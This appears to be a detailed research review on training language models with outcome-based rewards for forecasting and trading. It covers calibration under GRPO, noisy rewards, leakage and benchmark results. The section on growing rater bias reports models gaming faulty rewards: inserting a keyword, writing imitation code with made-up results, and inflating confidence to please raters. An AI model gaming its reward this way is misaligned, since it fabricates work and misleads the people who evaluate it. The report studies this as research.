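| Raters' bias b | Outcomes needed to do better |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 21 |
| 0.01 | about 85 |
| 0.005 | about 340 |

A bias of 0.02 in B's favor would put B ahead by 0.01, and collecting more ratings would not correct the mistake. With 21 outcomes, A comes out ahead about 72% of the time. With a bias of 0.005, the raters get the size of the lead wrong by half but still rank A first, whether the bias favors A or B. A developer who needs only the order could keep using those ratings even with well over 340 outcomes available.

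A developer rarely knows the bias b and has to measure it by comparing ratings with outcomes. Detecting a bias of 0.005 at 1.96 standard errors takes about 1,300 outcomes, nearly four times the number needed for outcomes to become more accurate than the ratings.

### Outcomes that share their luck

The calculation also assumes independent outcomes. But a polling error can affect every race on election night, and most shares fall when the market falls. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, then n of them carry as much information as

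n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies this formula to repeated answers from one language model, and it holds equally for outcomes. With ρ = 0.05, 340 outcomes count as about 19. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20, so outcomes this closely linked would never overtake ratings with a bias of 0.02. More outcomes of the same kind won't help, but questions from other subjects and other months will, because they lower ρ.

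Several forecasts of one event are an extreme case because they all share one outcome. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events and had it forecast each one on several dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasts. The extra dates can teach the model how to use early and late information, but there were still only 1,028 outcomes. For their tests, they calculated margins of error by resampling whole events, so that four forecasts of one election were not counted as four independent outcomes.

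### Levy's coin-flip test

Telling two fixed forecasters apart is easier than training a model, which has to improve while the luck averages out. Levy tested whether it can, using school arithmetic problems whose right answers are known. Levy kept the problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with three kinds of reward:

- **Regular.** The model earned more the closer its answer was to the right one, and also for using the required format.
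- **Randomized.** The right answer served as a probability. For an answer of 60, a simulated coin came up 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, and the model earned more the closer it was to the result of that flip.
- **Format only.** The model earned a reward for the format and nothing for the answer.

The randomized reward imitates forecasting, where the best answer is a probability but the trainer sees only what happened. The regular reward imitates a hypothetical case where the trainer knows the true probability.

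| Reward | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Regular | about 0.75 |
| Format only | about 0.675 |
| Randomized | about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.025 across seeds |

A seed is the starting number for the random draws, so a new seed means new coin flips. In the first two runs, one randomized model landed closer to the regular result and the other closer to the format-only result, so Levy repeated the test. After 512 problems, the average randomized model was four standard deviations below the regular one, which is a convincing difference. It was also one standard deviation below the model that had learned nothing from its answers, but that could be chance. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful, then turned to market prices as labels for real events.

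The thesis's experiments used the standard form of GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy reported having since learned that removing this step improves calibration. Levy now believes that keeping it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

### How GRPO turns luck into overconfidence

GRPO weights each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. To see what dividing by the standard deviation does, suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Half of the model's forecasts are 0.7 and half are 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

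1. If the event happens, the forecasts of 0.7 earn −0.09 and those of 0.8 earn −0.04. The average is −0.065, so the 0.8 forecasts are 0.025 above it.
2. If the event does not happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.64, and the 0.8 forecasts are 0.075 below the average.
3. Without the division, the expected weight of a 0.8 forecast is 0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005. Over many such questions, training moves the model toward 0.7, as it should.
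4. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.025 if the event happens and 0.075 if it does not. After the division, the 0.8 forecasts get a weight of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Their expected weight is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training moves the model toward 0.8.

Exaggerating a forecast usually brings a small gain but occasionally brings a large loss. A proper scoring rule discourages exaggeration because the large losses outweigh the small gains, but the division makes the losses and gains the same size. The same thing then happens between 0.8 and 0.9, and the forecasts keep rising.

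Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the general form. For a true chance p and a forecast f, the expected weight is approximately

p × (r(f,1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(f,0) − μ₀) / σ₀

Here r(f,1) is the reward if the event happens and r(f,0) is the reward if it does not. In each case, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and the division does no harm. Once the forecasts cluster above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for being confident and wrong. The model therefore becomes more confident, and the gap between σ₀ and σ₁ widens.

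The first test used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". With standard GRPO, the model ended up giving 99%, the highest available probability, to every category with a true rate above one half, and 1% to every category below it. In the second test, a language model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on real biology experiments to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a cell.

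| Test | Algorithm | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| Simulated questions | GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| Gene experiments | Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| Gene experiments | GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.68 |

The fix is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. For a group of G answers, the expected weight is then (G − 1)/G times the correct one, so training moves in the right direction. PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that skip this division, were also well calibrated. Accuracy, which counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

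Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. There the division acts as if it divided each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaled the results to add up to one. Depending on the spreads, this can exaggerate the forecast, flatten it or shift probability from one outcome to another. They also trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, with and without the division. The division led to exaggerated forecasts, and both the Brier and logarithmic scores worsened over training, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same.

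The division may also explain why Levy's randomized models did no better than the format-only one. Suppose the right answer is 60 and the model sometimes says 70. The answer of 70 scores better on 60% of coin flips, and if the group contains only these two answers, the division counts every win equally, regardless of margin. The wrong answer then gets a positive expected weight even though its expected score is worse. So Levy's test can't separate the harm done by noisy outcomes from that done by the algorithm, and it would be worth repeating without the division.

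### Random errors and systematic errors

Other researchers have studied wrong rewards in mathematics and programming, where they can check answers reliably and add errors on purpose. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct. A systematic error depends on some other property of the question or output, such as a keyword or a format, and the model can learn to produce or avoid that property.

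Random errors mostly slow training down. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a checker that accepts some share of the correct answers and some share of the wrong ones. J is the first share minus the second. If J is positive, the model being trained improves, more slowly the smaller J is, and in theory reaches the same final accuracy as with perfect rewards. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The paper's experiments with programming tasks also showed the change from improving to getting worse at zero.

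The same analysis applies to outcome noise when the model has to answer yes or no. If an event has a 70% chance, the better answer, "yes", earns the reward 70% of the time and "no" earns it 30% of the time, so J is 0.4. For an event with a 55% chance, J is only 0.1. In forecasting, though, one surprising outcome reverses the rewards of the whole group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that if this happens with probability p, the expected weights are (1 − 2p) times the correct ones, so the direction is right as long as p is below one half. For the 70% event, p is 0.3 and the factor is again 0.4.

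Plesner and colleagues also measured the effect of incorrect rewards on a programming task. Reversing the rewards of whole groups 20% of the time lowered Qwen3 8B's score by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing them 30% of the time lowered it by about two, although the margins of error allow for larger losses. At an error rate of 10%, reversing individual answers did more damage than reversing whole groups. These small losses are encouraging for training on outcomes, but the errors partly canceled because the researchers drew new random ones each time the model returned to a problem. Errors would not cancel this way if a model trained repeatedly on the same election, because the result would reflect the same luck each time.

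Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two results from Lv and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 76% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%. The survey also found that random errors lower final accuracy when training stops after a fixed number of steps, or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

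Results that seem to contradict this tolerance often concern a different kind of error. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong answer keys lowered performance in mathematics by 8–10%. They also found that earlier reports of successful training on entirely wrong data had relied on data that included correct answers. Their wrong keys were a model's own mistakes, so each key consistently rewarded a plausible error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

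### Why the raters' bias grows during training

The crossover was calculated with a constant b, but b is an average over the outputs that raters see, and training changes those outputs. Each training step reinforces the highest-rated outputs, some of which are better than the rest and some only overrated. Making a forecast sound more confident is usually easier than making it more accurate, so the overrated share tends to grow. The error is systematic because the model controls the wording that causes it.

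Egashira and colleagues observed the process in arithmetic, where they could check every answer. They altered the checker to also accept wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so almost every answer earned the full reward, and the model stopped improving. The result was worse when the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Raters who prefer confident forecasts also err in one direction.

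In another version, any answer containing a chosen word earned the reward. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy ended at 0.6%. A model trained with the correct checker reached 85.6%.

The bias also grows when a language model does the rating. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a model on medical answers that a weaker model graded against written criteria. The share of mistakes among criteria the grader newly marked as met rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger grader showed no such trend, so better raters can limit the bias.

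If training raises the raters' bias, b, from 0.005 to 0.02, the number of outcomes needed to beat the ratings falls from about 340 to about 21. The noise in the outcomes stays the same, provided the model can't influence the events. A developer who measures the bias only before training will therefore overestimate how many outcomes are needed.

Occasional use of a correct signal can help. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the correct one every tenth step, the models that had leveled off recovered most of the lost accuracy. The "python" model still collapsed and needed the correct checker every second step. Their correct checker was exact, but a single outcome is noisy, so a forecasting model would probably need more frequent correction.

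## What has training on resolved events done for forecasting models?

Noisy outcomes slow a model's learning but don't stop it. Since 2025, several teams have trained language models on the outcomes of thousands of real events, and in nearly every test the models forecast later events better than they did before training. How far these results apply to forecasting the real future depends on where the questions came from, what the model could read and how the developers handled the delay before outcomes were known.

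### Market questions and the Brier score

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and then stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. If the answer contained no readable probability, the reward was −1, the worst possible value. A second round added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

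The test set had 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| o1, then a leading OpenAI model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the starting model and the market. The lead over the much larger o1 was barely statistically significant. The best version trained on the 10,000 market questions alone scored 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and pooling seven forecasts brought the score to 0.190, but because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much the generated questions contributed.

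A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. To test this, Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every question, choosing whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast and adding a cent to the price for costs. The trained model made a profit of $52 on purchases of $433, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. But every model made money, even the untrained one, so the simulated prices may have been easier to beat than real ones. The simulation assumed that a share was still available within a cent of the last quoted price.

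Without safeguards, training went wrong in two ways. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rewards overconfidence, and it produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. For a question on whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model's output described this as extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%, but some answers mixed English and Chinese or stopped mid-word. The Brier score depends only on the final probability, so it does not penalize garbled reasoning that ends in a usable number.

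Turtel and colleagues therefore subtracted points for gibberish, text in other languages and missing explanations, and could add some for a good explanation. With these guardrails and the larger dataset, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and garbled answers became rarer but did not disappear. The guardrails amount to a small rubric reward, so even this model, trained to match outcomes, was rewarded partly for how its answers read.

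### A predictor and a resolver

The follow-up, *Future-as-Label*, used no human question-writers. Turtel and colleagues froze a news archive at a given date and had a language model use only that archive to write yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model in training, called the predictor, made four forecasts per question using only the frozen archive. The resolver, a fixed copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined from later sources whether the event had occurred. Each forecast's reward was its logarithmic score minus the average of the four.

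The resolver had no access to the forecasts, so confident wording could not sway its verdicts the way it might sway a rater's. But if the resolver tends to treat unreported events as events that did not happen, the predictor can learn this tendency from the questions alone and will then forecast the resolver's verdicts rather than the events. Turtel and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they infer that the resolver's mistakes add noise but give the predictor nothing to exploit.

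Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 5,120 questions. One test used 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the other used 500 generated questions.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 |
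| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Taking the median of several forecasts hardly helped, so the gain came from training. But the untrained model was weak, and its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Training cut calibration error on the Metaculus questions from 0.218 to 0.104, so much of the gain may have come from better calibration rather than a better understanding of events.

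### Questions written from the news

One weakness of training on yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning still reaches the right answer about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister in July 2025. One language model wrote three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected unclear questions, kept at most one per article and rewrote those that revealed the answer. This left 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 questions.

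The model in training gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. An adapted Brier score, on which higher is better, gives it 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If its best guess has a chance c of being right, an honest report of q = c earns, on average,

c(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − c)c² = c²

If a model honestly reports a probability c that its answer is right, its expected reward is c². For a guess with a 10% chance, that is 0.01, barely above the zero it gets for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. Models trained on this reward answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward to c + c², or 0.11 for the same guess. The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best to report it honestly. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers,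 and accuracy rose. A model rewarded only for right answers was badly calibrated and scored below zero, which is worse than if it had claimed no confidence in any answer.

OpenForecaster-8B was tested on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, written from five news outlets not used in training. It got a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about 15 times its size, and answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B, though fewer than some other large models. With only 302 questions, small differences between models could be luck. The evidence that training improved the model is stronger, because the same training also helped models from other families. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained 25 percentage points in accuracy. But training on open-ended questions alone did not improve answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training mix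 included 2,000 of those.

### One outcome, several forecasts

The forecasters in these studies worked from articles or headlines that other people or programs had selected. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues made the search part of the training. Their model searches a dated news archive, reads the articles it finds, can run calculations, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. It does this on several dates before the event resolves, and each forecast is scored against the same eventual outcome.

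A forecaster of this kind can miss available evidence or misjudge the evidence it finds. Ye and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, its expected loss exceeds that of perfect use of the archive by the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap.

Suppose the articles that the model found fit two equally likely situations. In the first, everything published by that date would support a forecast of 80%, and in the second, 40%. The best forecast from the articles is then 60%, but the model says 70%. With the squared error of the Brier score, the gaps are:

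- information gap: the average of (0.8 − 0.6)² and (0.4 − 0.6)², which is 0.04;
- reporting gap: (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01.

They add up to 0.05, the average squared distance between the model's 70% and the forecasts that the whole archive supports.

To test whether training had improved the model's searches or its use of evidence, Ye and colleagues gave several models without search tools the articles it had found before and after training. All of them forecast better with the articles found after training, but only by 0.011 to 0.016 Brier points. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of this second gain remained when the models saw no articles, which suggests that the trained model had mainly learned better starting probabilities for questions of this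 type.

The tests covered March to May 2026. Forecast-Dojo consists of Polymarket events with dated news, and FutureX is a separate collection of forecasting questions. The scores below sum the squared errors for every possible answer, so they range from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the Brier scores above.

| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 |
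| OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

A model trained with OpenForecaster's method did slightly worse on Forecast-Dojo than the untrained model, although the difference could be chance. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on ready-made evidence makes a model search less for its own, since the trained model used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, against 12.4 for the untrained model. AlphaBet remained well behind the crowd. On a geometric average, it gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it, compared with just under half for the untrained model.

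### Replaying the past or waiting for the future

All the studies so far dealt with delay by replaying events that had already resolved, which makes the reward available at once.

Thinking Machines now publishes a replay recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, for customers of its training service. The recipe uses 1,024 prediction-market questions. It trains on events that closed before 20 October 2025, tests on events that first appeared on or after that date, and drops the 49 events that were open across the boundary. On 256 test questions, Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.171, and GLM-5.3's from 0.205 to 0.153. Nearly 90% of each gain came in the first pass through the questions. During the second pass, Qwen's score worsened to 0.193 before it recovered, so a developer who stopped then would have seen only a small gain.

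In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once, because a model trained on the same question again can memorize its outcome. They put the questions in date order, but Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between date order and random order.

FutureWorld, the daily system described earlier, waits for events to resolve instead of replaying past ones. It fills in each reward the next evening and then updates the model. Han and colleagues ran it for eight days with 500 questions a day and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They had all nine versions of each model, from day 0 to day 8, answer the same 500 new questions on the same day, so that no version had access to fresher news than another. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved with each day of training.

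On average, the system found no usable result for about 36% of the questions when it checked, and it discarded them permanently. That left roughly 320 events a day. The discarded questions were probably not a random sample, since postponed events and events covered by slow-publishing sources drop out more often. Han and colleagues list this loss of data as a limitation, and it would get worse with questions that take longer to resolve.

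A live loop can handle longer questions in principle. A developer could ask six-month questions every day and, after the first six months, receive results every day. But each result would score a forecast made before the model's last six months of updates. Next-day questions dominate because they avoid this problem.

### How the future leaks into the past

Waiting for events to resolve has the great advantage that the answer can't leak, because it doesn't exist yet when the model makes its forecast. Replaying past events depends on keeping later information away from the model, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how often that fails.

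Some leaks come through the search engine. A search limited to dates before October 2024 returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October 2024. Sites update old pages without changing the date. Even when the dates are right, the ranking can reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the ranking reflected people's later interest in it.

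Information can also leak through the model itself, and Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage. A version of GPT-4o with an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues changed the cutoff in the prompt to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't rule out a good guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October, but they advise leaving a margin of a few months after the official cutoff or using the model's release date instead.

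The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. For example, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" appears in a collection of questions that had resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, because the question couldn't resolve to "no" until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Questions written from news reports have a similar weakness, because newspapers mostly report what happened. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time by using shortcuts in the questions.

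A small leak can distort a comparison. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on questions without a leak and a perfect 0 on the 5% of questions with one. Its average is 0.19, and the apparent gain of 0.01 is about as large as the lead Turtel and colleagues' model had over o1. If two models benefit equally from leaks, their order doesn't change, but a model that searches more thoroughly will also find more leaks.

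More than 40% of the training questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected still contained the answer in their text. A model trained on the unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, presumably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. After these leaks were removed, the same training improved forecasting.

The studies protect themselves to different degrees:

| Study | Protection | Remaining weakness |
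|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Test forecasts all date from after the last training outcome; test questions had a scheduled close before the researchers built the dataset; OpenAI's o3 flagged headlines with later information | The last two checks covered only the test questions |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Questions and evidence come only from articles published before the forecast date | Test forecasts begin on 1 February 2025, almost three months before the release of the starting model |
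| Chandak and colleagues | Fixed news archive; no articles from the last month before resolution; test events after the model's release | Newspapers report some events late, which makes them easier to "predict" |
| Ye and colleagues | Fixed news archive; training and test events after the model's release | Any wrong dates in the archive |
| Han and colleagues | Live questions | None from the future, but the model can look up betting odds |

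The weakness in *Future-as-Label* probably has little effect on its main result. If Qwen3-32B had learned many of the answers in its original training, it would have scored much better than 0.247 before the new training.

### From next-day questions to long horizons

FutureWorld gives tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas as an example of a next-day question. A model can do well on it by finding the latest weather forecast and allowing for a typical error. It is unclear whether learning to do this helps a model predict an election six months away, when no source comes close to giving the answer.

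Replay has its own bias toward short horizons. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained in date order carries what it learned from earlier events into later questions. When it reaches an event in June, it has already learned the news from May, so it practices forecasting only a few weeks ahead, even if the question is dated January. If the events come in random order, the model may learn who won an election before it has to forecast the primaries. Paleka and colleagues would like a method that stops the model from memorizing events while it learns to forecast, but they do not offer one.

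The model's knowledge cutoff also limits which questions can be used. If the cutoff was eleven months ago, no question asked since then with a one-year horizon can have resolved. Paleka and colleagues also note that the gap between knowledge cutoff and release has been shrinking, which leaves developers of the newest models with the least history to replay.

Some evidence suggests that skill carries over to longer horizons. In AlphaBet, training on several dates per event beat training on one date at every horizon, and the advantage grew as the horizon lengthened.

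| Time until resolution | Brier gain from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| Under 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3–7 days | 0.035 |
| 7–14 days | 0.051 |
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |

The test period lasted three months, so the last row is evidence about weeks rather than years. It also compares two kinds of outcome training, and part of the difference may be because the model trained on several dates had almost four times as many forecasting situations in its training data.

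To test longer horizons, Chandak and colleagues used questions that run as far as 2028. Nobody can score these yet, so they checked whether the model contradicted itself, for example by giving an event a 40% chance of happening by 2027 but a 30% chance by 2028. Training improved one measure of consistency by 44% and another by 19%. Consistency correlates with accuracy in tests where researchers can measure both, but a consistent model can still be wrong. None of these studies scored forecasts made a year ahead. For the six-month election forecast, a developer therefore has to extrapolate from encouraging results at horizons of a few weeks.

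### Models against markets and superforecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the questions that forecasting tournaments usually ask. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. As Epoch AI explains, ForecastBench asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers cannot leak from training data. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Its later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated the trend to parity in November 2026.

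In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

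Another objection is that entrants could see the current price on the market questions, so parity there may mean that Cassi's system and the superforecasters had both learned when to leave the market's estimate alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but an outside analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), also found little sign of knowledge beyond the price. By 11 August, 442 of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had scored worse than the price they received, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

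Metaculus compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions in the same season, so it does not need to adjust for question difficulty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of top bots against a team of professional forecasters. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score per question | Significant win for the professionals |
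|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the separate Metaculus Cup, a bot ranked first on 20 August 2026 and bots held five of the top ten places. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, and that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a given party won an election.

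These standings are limited evidence about the effect of training on outcomes. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Better general-purpose models improve such a system whether or not they were trained on resolved events. Only the before-and-after comparisons isolate the effect of the training, and those mostly involve small models that started far behind the leaders.

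### The missing comparison with human ratings

None of these training studies compares outcomes with human ratings on equal terms. Their baselines are the same model without the extra training, larger models, combined forecasts, market prices, and other ways of training on outcomes. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues included Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but they used no human raters. Han and colleagues mention Echo, a live forecasting system from UniPat AI that learns from rubric rewards instead of outcomes, but they don't test the two rewards against each other.

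A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same questions for the same number of updates. One copy would learn from analysts' ratings of its forecasts, made before anyone knew the results, and the other would learn from the outcomes. Both would then forecast a new set of events. Replaying past events makes the outcome half of this experiment easy. The rating half is harder because analysts, unlike a model with an early enough training cutoff, know what has happened since the forecast date. They would have to rate forecasts of future events, and the researchers would have to wait for the results.

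## What do models learn when trading profit is the reward?

A developer can train a model on profit by replaying thousands of short trades from old prices. But most of the profit on a single trade is due to luck, and a model can raise its profits for a while without getting better at judging companies.

### How little a return reveals

Suppose a model has real skill at picking shares, and its picks beat the market by an average of 0.5% over ten trading days. That is about 12.6% a year, which would be an excellent record for a professional investor. A single share's return relative to the market might have a standard deviation of 30% a year, or about 6% over ten days. The model's advantage is then a twelfth of the standard deviation, so its picks beat the market about 53% of the time, compared with about half the time for random picks.

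Investors usually make this comparison with the Sharpe ratio:

S = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return is what a safe investment such as a short-term government bond pays, and the figures are usually yearly. For a stock picker, the market's return can take its place, which gives the model above a ratio of 12.6/30 = 0.42. After T years, the average excess return has a standard error equal to its yearly standard deviation divided by √T. It therefore lies S√T standard errors above zero on average, and reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 when

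T = (1.96 / S)²

| Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected result reaches the threshold | Years for an 80% chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 15 | about 31 |
| 1 | about 4 | about 8 |
| 2 | about 1 | about 2 |

The model with a ratio of 0.42 would need about 22 years of returns. Holding more shares would shorten the wait. If the model held 16 equally good picks whose luck was independent, the ratio would rise fourfold to 1.7, and 16 months would be enough. In practice, shares of the same kind tend to rise and fall together, so the gain is smaller. Recording returns every day instead of every ten days doesn't shorten the wait, because the yearly average is just as uncertain.

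The same arithmetic limits training. A year of prices contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, however many trades a developer simulates in each. If one industry did well that year, a model that happens to favor it will collect high rewards throughout.

### The reward in Trading-R1

A raw return also rewards a model for buying any share at all while the market is rising. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, designed a reward to prevent this. Their model reads news, prices and accounts for one company, writes an investment thesis, and ends with one of five decisions from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The reward starts from the excess return, which is the share's return minus that of a market benchmark over the same period. It then depends on the decision:

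- "Hold" earns a reward if the excess return stays within a neutral band around zero and a penalty if it leaves the band.
- A call in the right direction earns more for a larger move, up to a cap, and more if the strength of the call fits the size of the move. A fixed trading cost comes off.
- A call in the wrong direction brings a penalty that grows with the move and is larger than the matching reward. The trading cost comes off here too.

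For example, suppose the neutral band is 1%, the cap is 5%, the penalty factor is 1.5, the trading cost is 0.05, and moves above 3% justify a strong call. If the share beats the market by 4%, the reward is 0.75 for "strong buy", 0.35 for "buy", −1.13 for "hold" and −1.25 for "sell".

Xiao and colleagues used this reward in a prototype, Trading-R0, which failed. They had added it to a reward for well-organized writing, and the model alternated between tidy reports without any analysis and noisy guesses. In the final version, the model learns structure first, then the use of quotations and sources, and finally the decision. The researchers also replaced the excess return with labels. For each day, they combine the share's returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by its recent volatility, and rank the results. The top 15% of days become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", and only the bottom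 3% "strong sell". An exact match scores 1, and the worst mistake carries a penalty of 2.25.

The published description leaves some doubt about what this version rewards. The text refers to forward returns, but the printed algorithm compares each day's price with earlier ones. A model trained on such labels would learn to describe the recent trend, which is already in its input. The text also says that false optimism should receive a larger penalty than false pessimism, because markets fall faster than they rise. The printed reward table does the opposite for the most extreme errors, with a penalty of 2.25 for a "strong sell" that should have been a "strong buy" and 2.00 for the reverse.

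In a simulation covering June to August 2024, Trading-R1 earned an average of 5.0% across five shares and an index fund, against 3.2% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4.1. Trading-R1's annualized Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, but the standard error over three months is about 2, so chance could explain any one of them. Temporal leakage is also a risk. The training data ran from January 2024 to May 2025 with only the test months removed, so the model trained on later news that could refer back to that summer. Xiao and colleagues recommend the model for research support and advise against using it where the stakes are high.

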